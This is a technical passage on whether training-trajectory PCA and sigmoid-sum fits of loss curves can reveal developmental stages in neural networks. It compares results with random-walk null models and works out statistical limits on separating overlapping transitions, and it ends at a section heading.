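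A later version of the paper keeps the same LLC boundaries but omits essential dynamics. In that version, Hoogland and colleagues cite earlier work on how hard it is to study neural networks with dimensionality reduction.

### Sharp points and sparse checkpoints

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues plotted PCA paths for transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. The plots contained a sharp point that looked like an abrupt change of direction. Hoogland and colleagues used more checkpoints and saw a smooth vertex instead. They attribute the sharp point to the small number of checkpoints in the earlier plots.

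This explanation is plausible because straight lines between a few points on a smooth curve meet at corners, but the comparison involves different models. Deleting most of the checkpoints from the small model's run and replotting it would show whether its smooth turn also becomes a sharp point. Even if it does, having few checkpoints would not explain why the curve turns.

### PCA of a random walk

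A random walk moves by an independent random step at each checkpoint. Suppose the walk has n positions, each step has length 1, and the space has far more than n dimensions. Random steps in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the positions at times s and t is about |t − s|. These distances determine the principal-component scores, apart from their signs.

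The total variance comes first. The squared distances of all the positions from their average add up to the squared distances between all pairs, divided by n:

(1/n) · Σ_{s<t} (t − s) = (n² − 1)/6

For the scores, PCA needs the eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between the centred positions. On sequences that average to zero, the inverse of this matrix is a simple second-difference matrix. It has 2 on the diagonal, except for a 1 in the first and last entries, and −1 next to the diagonal. Its eigenvectors are cosines,

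vₖ(t) = cos(πk(t − 1/2)/n)

because vₖ(t − 1) + vₖ(t + 1) = 2 cos(πk/n) · vₖ(t). The eigenvalue is 2 − 2 cos(πk/n), and the variance along component k is its reciprocal, which is close to n²/(π²k²) when n is large. Dividing by the total variance gives the share of each component:

6/(π²k²), or 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07 for the first three

For a random walk, the PC1 score is half a period of a cosine, so it moves in one direction throughout the run. The PC2 score is a full period and turns around halfway through the run, while the PC3 score turns after one third and again after two thirds. Since cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. Its vertex falls halfway through the run, even though nothing happened at that time. Other pairs of scores trace more complicated loops and waves, known as Lissajous curves.

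*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derived these results for long walks in many dimensions. In a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the measured scores generally differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. The results also hold when steps are larger in some directions than in others, provided the steps spread over many more dimensions than there are steps.

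They also recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, while it learned to classify photographs. In the middle of training, the paths of the weights strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that PC1 had a larger share of the variance. A steady drift would have this effect, because in a long random walk with drift, PC1 follows the drift and the other components behave as they would without it.

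The cosines persist for a while even when the walk is pulled towards a minimum. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein modelled this pull by shrinking the distance from the minimum by a fraction α at each step. A walk that starts at the minimum then behaves like a free random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 500 steps when α is 0.001. Real loss surfaces have many directions with hardly any pull, and those directions come to dominate the PCA.

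The effect can easily mislead people who know their data well. *The purposeful drunkard*, an online post about this problem, gives a first-hand account of seeing similar curves in samples of a network's weights and concluding that the sampler must have a hidden bias. The post shows that a 250-step random walk seems to have a direction in 25 dimensions, and that this impression grows stronger in 100 and 500.

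### Comparing the variance shares

The table compares the models' variance shares with those of three simple processes. Models usually change less per step later in training, so the average squared step in the slowing walk falls in proportion to 1/t. The last row describes a run with five equally long stages, separated by four sudden changes of equal size in unrelated directions.

| Process | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | All other components |
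|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Regression model | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Slowing random walk | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Five equal stages | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The language model's shares are very close to those of both random walks, so they provide no evidence of stages. They are evidence against the simplest picture of stages, in which nothing changes except at four transitions. Four transitions could produce only one component beyond PC3, and its share couldn't exceed PC3's 0.07. The remaining 0.22 must be spread across at least three more components, so the outputs must also have changed in other ways, whether through further learning or random movement.

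The regression model resembles neither walk, because its PC1 has about eight times the variance of its PC2. Either a random walk with drift or one dominant transition could explain this ratio. The second stage accounts for 83 percent of the total drop in loss, which is consistent with a dominant transition.

The turning points also come at different times in the slowing walk. Its principal-component scores are Bessel functions of the square root of time. Over 50,000 steps with evenly spaced checkpoints, PC2 turns at about step 14,900, and PC3 turns at about steps 7,100 and 23,800. The language model's forms came at steps 7,000 and 17,700. A turning point at roughly the right time is therefore only weak evidence of a stage boundary, particularly when the model changes fastest at the start.

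### Many staggered transitions

A random walk is a natural null model for a network that changes randomly without learning, but a network that learns many things one after another can have exactly the same PC scores as a random walk.

Suppose that each checkpoint completes one sudden transition, that all transitions are equally large, and that each changes the outputs in an unrelated direction. The positions at times s and t then differ by |t − s| transitions, so their squared distance is |t − s|, as in the random walk, and PCA must give the same scores and variance shares. If the transitions are instead spread evenly over the logarithm of time, the result is the slowing walk. In both cases, every transition is real, but PCA still produces smooth waves with turning points that mark no boundary.

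Neuroscientists have had this problem with recordings of brain activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Maxwell Shinn, who applied PCA to signals that are smooth and have the same shape but occur at different times. The components oscillate even though none of the signals does. The sigmoids that Wang and colleagues fitted to individual tokens also have much the same shape and differ mainly in when they occur.

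The leading components also say very little about how sudden the transitions are. Giving each transition a width s multiplies the variance of component k by about

(x / sinh x)², where x = π²ks/T

and T is the length of the run. For a width of 500 steps in a 143,000-step run, this lowers the variance of PC3 by only 0.4 percent. The reduction reaches 28 percent at the 29th component, but in a random walk that component has just 0.07 percent of the total variance. An analyst who keeps three components therefore can't tell instantaneous transitions from ones of this width.

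### What agreement between planes adds

Hoogland and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. In an appendix on the pitfalls of PCA, they treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and accept that a turning point alone is not good evidence of an important event. They also warn against dismissing every wave-like score, since many of the scores in their models looked like cosines during only part of training, whereas those of a random walk do so throughout. To guard against smoothing artefacts, they disregard bends that appear in only one plane and look for vertices or cusps in all three.

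Some of this agreement is automatic, because when one score turns around, the path usually bends in both planes that include it. At the midpoint of a random walk with constant speed, for instance, the turn in PC2 creates a vertex in the PC1-PC2 plane and another in the PC2-PC3 plane. The path is briefly straight in the third plane, PC1-PC3, so the walk has no form at that point. The third plane therefore does provide additional evidence.

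The timing of the turns is more informative. In a high-dimensional random walk, even one whose speed varies, PC2 turns once and PC3 turns twice, with the PC2 turn always between the two PC3 turns. This is because the slopes of the scores behave like the modes of a vibrating string, where the still points of successive modes alternate. In the language model, PC2 and PC3 both turned near step 7,000. Since PC2 has about twice the variance of PC3, a random walk could bring their turns so close together only if much of its movement happened around then.

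The coincidence therefore suggests a burst of change between the checkpoints near step 7,000, but doesn't show what kind of change. The burst could come from a new ability, larger optimiser steps, or a wider gap between checkpoints.

The definition of a form, taken literally, is also stricter than the plots suggest. If the same point Q works in all three planes, subtracting one plane's equations from another's gives separate conditions on each score. Together, these conditions require every score to have zero slope at that moment, so the whole path would stop. Hoogland and colleagues report no such stop. They derive the conditions but check only the first condition, which requires each score either to have zero slope or to equal the matching coordinate of Q. Even this condition holds only approximately. At the language model's first form, the PC1 score was 109 and the coordinate of Q was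 99, and at the second they were −31 and −21.

As another check, they plot the model's squared distance from Q over training without any smoothing. The plot has a flat bottom near the time of the form, as the definition requires. But the centre of an osculating circle is always almost the same distance from nearby points on the curve, so any vertex, including the one in a random walk, would give a similar flat stretch in its own plane.

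### PC1 as a developmental clock

In a comment under *The purposeful drunkard*, a researcher who has used the method argues that some of the turning points are meaningful. If a process develops in stages, the commenter says, PC1 tends to track how much development has happened rather than how much time has passed, and the turning point of PC2 tends to mark the midpoint of development. The commenter reports seeing this in several systems but calls the general claim a conjecture that they have only partly proved.

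A simple case supports a weaker version of the idea. Suppose a run consists of many small transitions in unrelated directions, with half in the first 10 percent of the run and the rest spread evenly over the remaining 90 percent. The midpoint of development is then at 10 percent of the run. With evenly spaced checkpoints, PC2 turns at 40 percent, when two thirds of the transitions have happened. The early burst moves the turning point ahead of the run's midpoint in time, but the turning point still comes well after the developmental midpoint.

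In this example, a random walk that moves faster at the start would have the same turning point, because the clock responds to the rate of change, whatever causes it. A period in which every plotted score is flat is better evidence for a stage, since the scores must be flat when the outputs stop changing. But flat scores don't prove that the outputs have stopped changing, because they may still be moving in directions that the plotted components leave out.

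### Choosing a null model

One reader of *The purposeful drunkard* suggested testing for structure by resampling the data to break up its correlations, then comparing the variances of the components before and after. Shuffling each output separately across checkpoints leaves noise without memory, in which no component has a large share of the variance. A random walk has 61 percent of its variance in PC1, so it would pass this test as highly structured.

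A better null model preserves each checkpoint's dependence on earlier ones. To build it, the analyst can compute the change in outputs between neighbouring checkpoints, flip the sign of a random half of these changes, and add them up again. The new path moves just as far at every step but no longer tends to continue in the same direction. If it has the same turning points as the original, they reflect only how fast the model was changing. If the original differs clearly from hundreds of such paths, successive changes were related, as they would be during a transition lasting several checkpoints. Steady drift could also cause this difference, so a second null model should include drift.

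Protein researchers use a simpler check, which is to measure the cosine content of each component. *Covariance analysis*, a page in the manual for the simulation software GROMACS, describes this measure, which is high when a component's score closely follows the cosine expected from random diffusion. A teaching page from the Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry explains that a high value means the simulation hasn't yet reached equilibrium, but doesn't make the component's direction meaningless. Likewise, in a neural network, PC1 may well separate two real kinds of prediction even when its curve over time has the same shape as that of a random walk.

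The null model also has to match how the analyst runs PCA. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, studied the weights of a 51-million-parameter language model every 200 steps. Xu measured all positions from the starting weights and didn't subtract the average position, arguing that centring would remove the steady drift. PC1 then accounted for 78 to 81 percent of the squared movement in every block. Xu concluded that training follows one dominant direction, which the paper calls the backbone.

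Without centring, however, the kth component of a random walk has a share of 8/(π²(2k − 1)²), which is 81 percent for the first. Xu also repeated the analysis after scaling each position to the same length, and found shares of about 71 and 12 percent for the first two components, compared with about 69 and 13 percent for a random walk. Centring wouldn't have hidden a steady drift either, because subtracting the average moves the origin without changing the direction of a straight path.

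Some of the other evidence for the backbone is also weaker than it looks. Xu found that early in training, 200-step updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to 0.32 with the backbone, far above the roughly 0.01 expected for unrelated directions. But the backbone is a weighted sum of about 50 such updates, so even in a random walk the early updates would have a similarity of about 0.2 with it.

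A random walk can't explain everything Xu found, though. The main directions of movement before and after step 4,000 had a similarity of 0.32, whereas those of two separate parts of a random walk in millions of dimensions would have almost none. Replacing the AdamW optimiser with simpler ones also changed the shape of the path. These comparisons are better evidence of persistent movement than the size of PC1.

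### Comparing several runs

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* compares training runs by applying one principal-component analysis to all of them together, a technique called joint trajectory PCA. The transformers had 2.65 million parameters and learned linear regression from examples. Each was trained on a different number of hidden rules, from 1 to 32,768, except for one that was trained on an unlimited supply. When the number of rules is limited, a model can minimise its loss by memorising them. It can also use ridge regression, which works for new rules too.

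All the models made 16 predictions on each of the same 512 sequences, so every checkpoint was represented by a list of 8,192 numbers. The researchers stacked the checkpoints of all the models into one table and ran PCA once. They then calculated what a perfect memoriser and a perfect ridge regression would output on the same sequences, and placed these two solutions in the plot without having used them to choose the components.

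PC2 was related to the difference between the two solutions. Models trained on an intermediate number of rules first moved towards ridge regression, then turned away towards memorisation. An independent measure supported this turn, as the loss on sequences generated by new rules first fell and later rose. A single random walk would also have a turn, but nothing would make it turn near ridge regression, or come closer to it in runs with more rules.

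Joint PCA also makes random movement less of a problem. If several models move randomly and independently from the same starting point, each goes in its own direction, so no component can capture much of the total variance. PC1 and PC2 together capture about 17 percent for ten independent random walks and about 8 percent for twenty. In the experiment, they captured 27.5 percent.

The plot omits the other 72.5 percent of the variance, so a path that seems to touch ridge regression may actually be far from it. The researchers therefore also measured each model's distance from both solutions using all of its outputs. Those distances show which solution a model was closer to at a given checkpoint, without relying on the shape of a PCA curve. This method requires knowing the candidate solutions in advance, which is rarely possible for a model trained on ordinary text.

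## Can a smooth curve be taken apart into separate sigmoids?

A principal-component score mixes all the transitions in a run, so it doesn't give the centre, width and size of each one. To estimate those, an analyst can fit the sum of transitions introduced earlier to a single curve, such as the average loss. The fit has to estimate the size aₖ, centre cₖ and width sₖ of each of K transitions, and usually K as well.

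### Why the sum is unique

Differentiating the noise-free curve removes the baseline and turns each sigmoid g into a pulse of area aₖ:

Σₖ (aₖ/sₖ) · g′((t − cₖ)/sₖ)

The function g′ is the density of the logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. If all the sizes have the same sign, dividing the curve's slope by their total gives the density of a mixture of K logistic distributions. Statisticians have studied since the 1960s when a mixture determines its components, and their theorems apply to noise-free curves.

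Shi, Zheng and Han (2012) state in *Identifiability of multivariate logistic mixture models* that two finite mixtures of one-dimensional logistic distributions are equal only if they have the same components in the same proportions, even when the widths differ. They rely on a theorem by Yakowitz and Spragins (1968), which builds on work by Teicher. The theorem shows that identifiability is equivalent to linear independence, meaning that no weighted sum of different components is zero everywhere unless all the weights are zero. Because the weights can have either sign, the result also covers transitions that raise the loss.

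Their proof has a gap when the widths differ, but a short argument fills it. If t can take complex values, a sigmoid with centre c and width s becomes infinite at c ± iπs, c ± 3iπs, c ± 5iπs and so on. The narrowest transition at any given centre therefore becomes infinite at a point where every other transition is finite. The other terms can't cancel it there, so a sum that is zero everywhere can't contain that transition. Repeating the argument rules out the remaining transitions one by one.

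The theorem has one more trivial exception besides relabelling and transitions that share both centre and width: a transition of size zero can have any centre and width. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) cites related uniqueness results for sums of hyperbolic tangents, which are rescaled sigmoids, and also has to exclude reflected pairs. Reflections are possible here because g(−z) = 1 − g(z), but requiring positive widths rules them out.

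Whether a curve can be split into transitions in only one way depends on the shape of the transitions. *Strong consistency of MLE for finite uniform mixtures* notes that some families of mixtures are unidentifiable even after allowing for relabelling. Straight ramps are an example, because a 1,000-step ramp is identical to two consecutive 500-step ramps of half the height.

The number of transitions must also be finite. *On consistency of the MLE under finite mixtures of location-scale distributions* (2025) points out that normal mixtures are not identifiable without this restriction. Likewise, a single sigmoid of width 2s equals a continuous spread of sigmoids of width s whose centres c follow the density sech(c/2s)/(2πs). To determine a continuous spectrum of learning times from the average loss, the analyst therefore needs to know the width of the individual sigmoids from another source,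 such as the losses of single tokens.

### Two sigmoids one width apart

Exact identifiability doesn't guarantee that a fit will work on real data. Suppose two transitions of equal width each account for half of a drop in the loss, and their centres are one width apart. The table compares their sum with a single sigmoid that is 5 percent wider and centred halfway between them. By symmetry, the differences before the midpoint have the same size as those after it, but the opposite sign.

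| Widths after the midpoint | Drop completed, two sigmoids | Drop completed, one wider sigmoid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 0 |
| 1 | 72.00% | 72.16% | −0.16 |
| 2 | 87.09% | 87.04% | +0.04 |
| 3 | 94.74% | 94.57% | +0.17 |
| 4 | 97.99% | 97.83% | +0.15 |

The two curves never differ by more than 0.18 percent of the total drop. They match this closely because splitting a sigmoid has almost the same effect as widening it. With t and d measured in widths, moving the two halves of a sigmoid g(t) a distance d apart changes the curve by about (d²/8) · g″(t), while widening it by a small fraction ε changes it by −ε · t · g′(t). These two functions have a correlation of 0.98. The ε that gives the closest match is about 0.048d², or roughly 5 percent at a separation ratio of 1.

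Heavy overlap also makes the estimates for each transition less precise. The next table gives approximate standard errors for two transitions with equal but unknown widths, assuming ten checkpoints per width, independent noise of 1 percent of the total drop, and plateaus long enough to fix the initial and final levels.

| Separation ratio | Error in each centre (widths) | Error in each size (points, true size 50) |
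|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 29 |

As the ratio falls from 4 to 1, the error in each centre grows about elevenfold and the error in each size nearly fiftyfold. The error in size grows more because making one transition larger and the other smaller, then shifting both centres to compensate, barely changes the curve. If the two widths can also differ, the error in size at a ratio of 2 rises from 3.9 to about 16 points.

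These figures come from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the curve responds to small changes in the parameters. With normal noise, no unbiased method can have smaller errors. The errors are proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checkpoints per width. On Pythia's regular grid, a transition 10,000 steps wide has ten checkpoints per width. A transition 1,000 steps wide has only one, so its errors are about three times larger.

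### How to fit the curves

The usual method is to fit the baseline, sizes, centres and widths by nonlinear least squares, which minimises the squared error. Once the centres and widths are fixed, ordinary linear regression gives the best baseline and sizes, so only the 2K centres and widths need a nonlinear search. This search improves an initial guess step by step, and a poor guess can lead to a solution that is only locally optimal. Analysts therefore repeat the search from many starting points.

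A wavelet transform can supply the starting values. Rządkowski (2024), in *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, compares the second differences of the data with the second derivative of a sigmoid, over all centres and widths. The strongest match gives the sigmoid's centre and width, and the strength of that match gives its size. *Quantitative Theory of Meaning. Application to Financial Markets. EUR/USD case study* (2024) warns that a strong wave can hide weaker ones in the same period, and recommends subtracting the strongest wave and repeating the search.

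Subtraction cannot separate the two transitions that are one width apart. The search first matches a single wide sigmoid halfway between the true centres. Subtracting it leaves small ripples, from which the search cannot recover either transition, so the analyst has to start a separate fit with two sigmoids.

Even a single sigmoid can be hard to fit. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, a 2025 study of small networks learning addition, excluded about 15 percent of its accuracy curves because the fitting routine failed on them. If the routine tends to fail on curves that don't look like sigmoids, the remaining curves will look more sigmoidal than the full set.

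Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an alternative for curves that only fall. It divides the drop between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints among the K transitions, in proportion to the current estimates of their pulses at that time. It then re-estimates each transition from its share and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. EM needs no derivatives with respect to the parameters, but it converges slowly when the pulses overlap. Noise also makes some drops negative, and these can't be treated as shares. Least squares is therefore usually the better choice for a measured loss curve.

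Both methods need a lower limit on the widths. A sigmoid much narrower than the gap between two checkpoints fits equally well anywhere inside the gap. The problem is worse in a sample of event times, because a component can shrink around a single observation and make the likelihood infinite. The paper on location-scale mixtures avoids this by giving all components the same width, and mentions penalised likelihood as an alternative.

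### Choosing the number of transitions

Adding a sigmoid never makes the best fit worse, so the squared error alone can't determine K. Information criteria also penalize the three extra parameters. With 154 checkpoints and known noise variance σ², Schwarz's criterion favors another sigmoid if the squared error falls by more than 3 ln(154) σ², or about 15σ². The threshold for Akaike's criterion is 6σ².

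In the one-width example, the misfit of the best single sigmoid adds only about 1.8σ² to the squared error, even when the analyst knows both plateau levels, so both criteria would usually select one transition. The noise would have to fall from 1 percent of the drop to about 0.35 percent for the misfit to reach Schwarz's threshold.

A likelihood-ratio test is an alternative, but its usual threshold is not justified here. With known normal noise, the test statistic is the fall in squared error divided by σ². The usual 5 percent threshold of 7.8 comes from Wilks's theorem, under which the statistic would follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom if the extra sigmoid were unnecessary. The theorem requires the true parameter values to be unique, but an unnecessary sigmoid has size zero, so its centre and width can take any value. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood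 Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, call this an indeterminate parameter problem, and one of their examples is a regression with a single jump at an unknown point.

The correct distribution comes from research on neural networks, because a sum of sigmoids in t is a neural network with one input and K hidden units. Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, showed that the fall in squared error from redundant units approaches σ² times the maximum of a squared Gaussian process. In effect, fitting a redundant unit is a search over every possible centre and width for the one that best matches the noise. The same kind of search raises the threshold for change points.

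Rynkiewicz's result restricts the parameters to a bounded range. Fukumizu found in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks* that without this restriction, two or more redundant units can make the likelihood ratio grow at least as fast as ln n. This is possible because two very steep sigmoids with opposite signs can together isolate the single noisiest checkpoint. Doing so typically reduces the squared error by about 8σ² with 154 checkpoints and 12σ² with 1,540.

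*Consistent estimation of the architecture of multilayer perceptrons* (2008) gives theoretical support for using Schwarz's criterion to choose the number of hidden units, even though the standard theory fails. The result is reassuring for long series, but it doesn't guarantee the right K for 154 checkpoints.

A parametric bootstrap gives a threshold for the data at hand. The analyst fits K transitions, simulates many curves from that fit with realistic noise, and fits both K and K + 1 transitions to each. The differences in squared error show how much an unnecessary sigmoid typically reduces it. Brazzale and Mameli describe this approach for normal mixtures, where the usual limiting distribution doesn't exist. For the same mixtures, *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models* (2009) developed a modified EM-based test that restores a chi-squared limit. That test applies to samples of independent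 observations, so an analyst can't simply transfer it to a loss curve.

Cross-validation fits the curve to some checkpoints and measures the error on the others. It tends to favour too many sigmoids when the noise is correlated, because the neighbours of a left-out checkpoint share much of its noise. Testing the fit on a run with another seed avoids this problem if the transitions come at the same times in both runs.

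Regularised deconvolution avoids choosing K in advance. The analyst assumes a pulse width, places a possible transition at every point on a fine grid, and penalises large or irregular sizes. The solution is a spectrum whose peaks are candidate transitions, but it depends on the assumed width. If the true width is twice as large, a perfect noise-free fit spreads one transition over a range of centres with a standard deviation of about 3.1 assumed widths. A penalty that favours a few isolated peaks could then split this range into several spurious transitions.

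### What forecasters learned from S-curves

Forecasters were splitting growth curves into sigmoids long before anyone applied the idea to neural networks. Meyer's *Bi-logistic growth* (1994) modelled systems with two phases of logistic growth, which could overlap or follow one another. In 1999, Meyer and others extended this to Loglet analysis, which splits a series into several logistic components. Loglet analysis works with the original series and its first differences, and *Triple Helix synergy and patent dynamics. Cross country compartison* (2024) presents its wavelet method as a complement to it.

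*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the most detailed account of the practical problems. Modis had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves over 22 years, and a simulation study with Alain Debecker added another 40,000. When the data covered about half of a curve and each point had an uncertainty of 10 percent, the estimated ceiling had an error of 20 percent at 95 percent confidence. Fitting programs also tended to put the ceiling too low. One forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later, despite an attempt to correct for this bias.

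If a transition is still under way at the last checkpoint, its estimated size is especially uncertain and probably too small. If training continues, the analyst may need a second sigmoid for the part of the drop that the first one missed.

Modis also found that, for a smooth succession, the new growth process should be 3 percent complete when the old one is about 90 percent complete. For equal widths, that is a separation ratio of 5.7, at which the errors in the earlier table are small. Transitions in a training run can overlap much more.

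A good fit doesn't show that the components are separate events, either. Modis notes that one large S-curve can be broken down into a cascade of smaller ones. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, described two pulses in the populations of England and Japan with a single logistic process whose upper limit rises along a sigmoid. In that model the second pulse depends on the first process, whereas in a sum of two sigmoids the pulses are independent.

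### When transitions are not logistic

The uniqueness theorem assumes that every transition is exactly logistic. If the true shape is different, extra sigmoids can correct for the mismatch and look like additional transitions.

Rządkowski fitted three sigmoids to a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and levels off slowly. The data came from one formula, with a ceiling of 100,000 and no noise. The fit had an R² of 0.999985 and a maximum error of 525, about half a percent of the ceiling.

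| Component | Size | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rise | 88,057 | 50 | 6.17 |
| Early decline | −10,919 | 33.55 | 5.12 |
| Late rise | 22,846 | 67.17 | 8.77 |

The curve contains only one transition, and two of the three components correct for its asymmetry. Rządkowski nevertheless suggests an economic interpretation of all three, in which the main rise is the spread of a product, the decline is resistance from competitors, and the late rise is a boost once their influence is limited. In a training run, an analyst could just as easily interpret the decline as an ability that the model lost and the late rise as another that it gained.

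In a solvable deep linear network, a mode's strength follows a logistic curve, but its share of the squared error drops asymmetrically. The best single sigmoid differs from this drop by up to 1.7 percent of the drop's size, about ten times the largest difference in the one-width example. With ten checkpoints per width and 1 percent noise, this misfit adds about 120σ² to the fit's squared error. Schwarz's criterion would almost certainly favor a second sigmoid for this single mode, even though it would miss the second of two real logistic transitions one width apart.

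Before counting transitions, analysts can check whether a curve is Gompertz or logistic. Franses (1994), in *A Method to Select Between Gompertz and Logistic Trend Curves*, proposed a test that needs only one additional regression. It uses the logarithm of the relative growth rate, which falls in a straight line for a Gompertz curve but bends for a logistic one. The test works for a single clean transition, but overlapping transitions can also bend the line.

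The loss on a single token is ambiguous in the same way. Kangaslahti and colleagues discuss "polygenic" examples, which combine several skills, so a second sigmoid in a token's loss could represent either another skill or the asymmetry of a single drop.

A power-law loss curve can be split into almost any number of transitions. On the logarithmic axis x = ln t, a loss of t^(−α) becomes e^(−αx). Sigmoids of any width w below 1/α add up to exactly this curve if their centres c cover the whole axis and their sizes are proportional to e^(−αc). Changing w only multiplies all the sizes by the same constant.

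A discrete set of sigmoids works almost as well. For α = 0.3, the sigmoids can have width 0.5 and centres spaced a factor of 2.7 apart in training steps, or width 1 and centres a factor of 7.4 apart. Either set matches the power law to within 0.02 percent if the series continues beyond both ends of the run. Between steps 1,000 and 143,000, the first set has about five transitions and the second has two or three. Neither count describes how the model learned, and the same curve could come from gradual improvement with no transitions.

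A fair test therefore also fits curves that are not sums of sigmoids. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, did compare different formulas, though none was a sum of sigmoids. They studied massive activations, internal values that can be thousands of times larger than is typical, in nine Pythia models. For each of 188 layers, they tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median and fitted

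f(t) = A e^(−λx) ln x + K, with x = γt + t₀

where K is the level that the curve eventually approaches. The average R² was 0.984. They compared this formula with two standard step-response curves, using R² and Akaike's criterion. The simpler alternative fitted much worse, but the other came close for some models. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model its average R² was 0.962, compared with 0.963 for a rewritten version of the main formula.

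The rewritten formula describes the same family of curves with different parameters, so a perfect search would find the same best fit with either formula. But for the 160-million-parameter model, the average R² rose from 0.81 with the original formula to 0.93 with the rewritten one, so the original search had evidently missed the best fit for some layers. An analyst comparing one sigmoid with two could likewise reject a model only because the search failed to find its best parameters.

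Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also interpret the peak in some layers as evidence of two stages of development. In those layers the ratio rises and then falls during training. But the fitting procedure required λ to be positive, which guarantees that the formula has exactly one peak. In many middle layers the ratio was still rising at step 143,000, so the fitted peak falls after the end of the run, where there are no checkpoints to confirm it.

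## Is there a density of transitions beyond which no method can separate them?

A fit may fail to separate two overlapping transitions because of the method used. To show that no method could do better, one has to find two different sets of transitions that produce nearly the same curve. If the noise hides the difference between the curves, every method will often mistake one set for the other.

### The two-point argument

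Statisticians call this reasoning Le Cam's two-point method. Suppose an analyst knows that a curve came from one of two sets of transitions, A or B, with equal chances. The analyst also knows every centre, width and size in both sets, and only has to choose between them. With independent normal noise of standard deviation σ, the difficulty of the choice depends on a single number:

δ = √(sum of squared differences between the two curves at the checkpoints) / σ

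The best test picks the curve with the smaller squared error. It is wrong with probability Φ(−δ/2), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. This error rate is 50 percent at δ = 0, 31 percent at δ = 1, 16 percent at δ = 2 and 5 percent at δ = 3.3.

Real analysts know much less than this, so they can't do better. A general method for recovering transitions would have to get both A and B right, so one well-chosen pair limits every method.

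For example, the two sigmoids in the previous section, which are one width apart, have a misfit of 1.8σ² from the closest single sigmoid. This gives δ = 1.34, so even the best test confuses one transition with two about one time in four.

The argument also limits the precision of dates. Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, gives the general form. If a date differs by h between A and B, then in at least one of the two cases the average error of any estimate is at least

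(h/2) · (1 − V)

where V is the total variation distance between the two distributions of the data. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and the best test has an error rate of (1 − V)/2. In the example, V is about 0.5, and the first transition comes half a width earlier if there are two. Any method for dating it therefore has an average error of at least an eighth of a width in one of the cases.

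### A train of equal transitions

Considering a longer series of transitions gives a limit on their density. The calculation below is original, not a published theorem, but it resembles a construction from normal curves in *Settling the Polynomial Learnability of Mixtures of Gaussians* (Moitra and Valiant, 2010).

Take a long train of transitions, each of size a and width s, with neighbouring centres a distance d apart. The rate of change is then a sum of identical pulses that repeats every d steps. The Poisson summation formula turns such a sum into a constant plus a series of waves:

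rate = (a/d) · [1 + Σₘ 2H(m/d) cos(2πmt/d)], for m = 1, 2, 3, …

H(f) = 2π²sf / sinh(2π²sf)

H is the Fourier transform of a logistic pulse with unit area. It gives the fraction of a wave with f cycles per step that remains after the pulse has blurred it. The first wave is by far the largest when the transitions overlap heavily, so the ripple they leave in the rate of change has relative size

R = 2x / sinh(x), with x = 2π²s/d

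For large x this is close to 4x·e^(−x), so the ripple shrinks exponentially as the transitions move closer together.

At any spacing, the ripple gives the noise-free rate a peak at every centre in the middle of the train, so a criterion based on separate peaks would count every transition as resolved. But the analyst measures the curve rather than its slope, and the ripple's amplitude in the curve is only R/2π times the size of one transition.

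For the two-point argument, let the second train have its centres halfway between those of the first. After adjusting the baseline, the two curves have the same average slope and opposite ripples, so they differ by at most aR/π. With n checkpoints spread evenly over the ripple,

δ² = n · a²R² / (2π²σ²)

and the best test is wrong 5 percent of the time when n is about 214σ²/(a²R²). The table gives this number for noise equal to a tenth of one transition's size.

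| Spacing in widths | Ripple in the rate of change | Ripple in the curve, relative to one transition | Checkpoints needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 4.9% | 23 |
| 4 | 14% | 2.3% | 106 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.58% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.032% | 510,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.010% | 0.0016% | 210 million |
| 1 | 0.00002% | 0.000003% | 48 trillion |

When transitions are one width apart, the ripple in the rate is two parts in ten million. Computers often store a loss as a 32-bit number, and the rounding error alone can then be larger than the ripple in the curve.

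Distinguishing a train of transitions from a perfectly steady decline takes four times as many checkpoints, because the curves differ by only half as much. If the transitions are two widths apart, an analyst would need about two million checkpoints to show that the model learned in steps at all.

The first transition in a train would reveal where the others are, but blending the two trains gradually can hide it. In the middle, set A has transitions only at the first series of centres and set B only at the second. Towards the ends, both sets gradually change to include both series, with each transition at half size. If the blending is slow enough, the ends add almost nothing to the difference between the curves.

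So there is no density at which exact identifiability fails, but resolvability falls away very quickly between about four widths and two.

### Why filtering doesn't help and more data helps slowly

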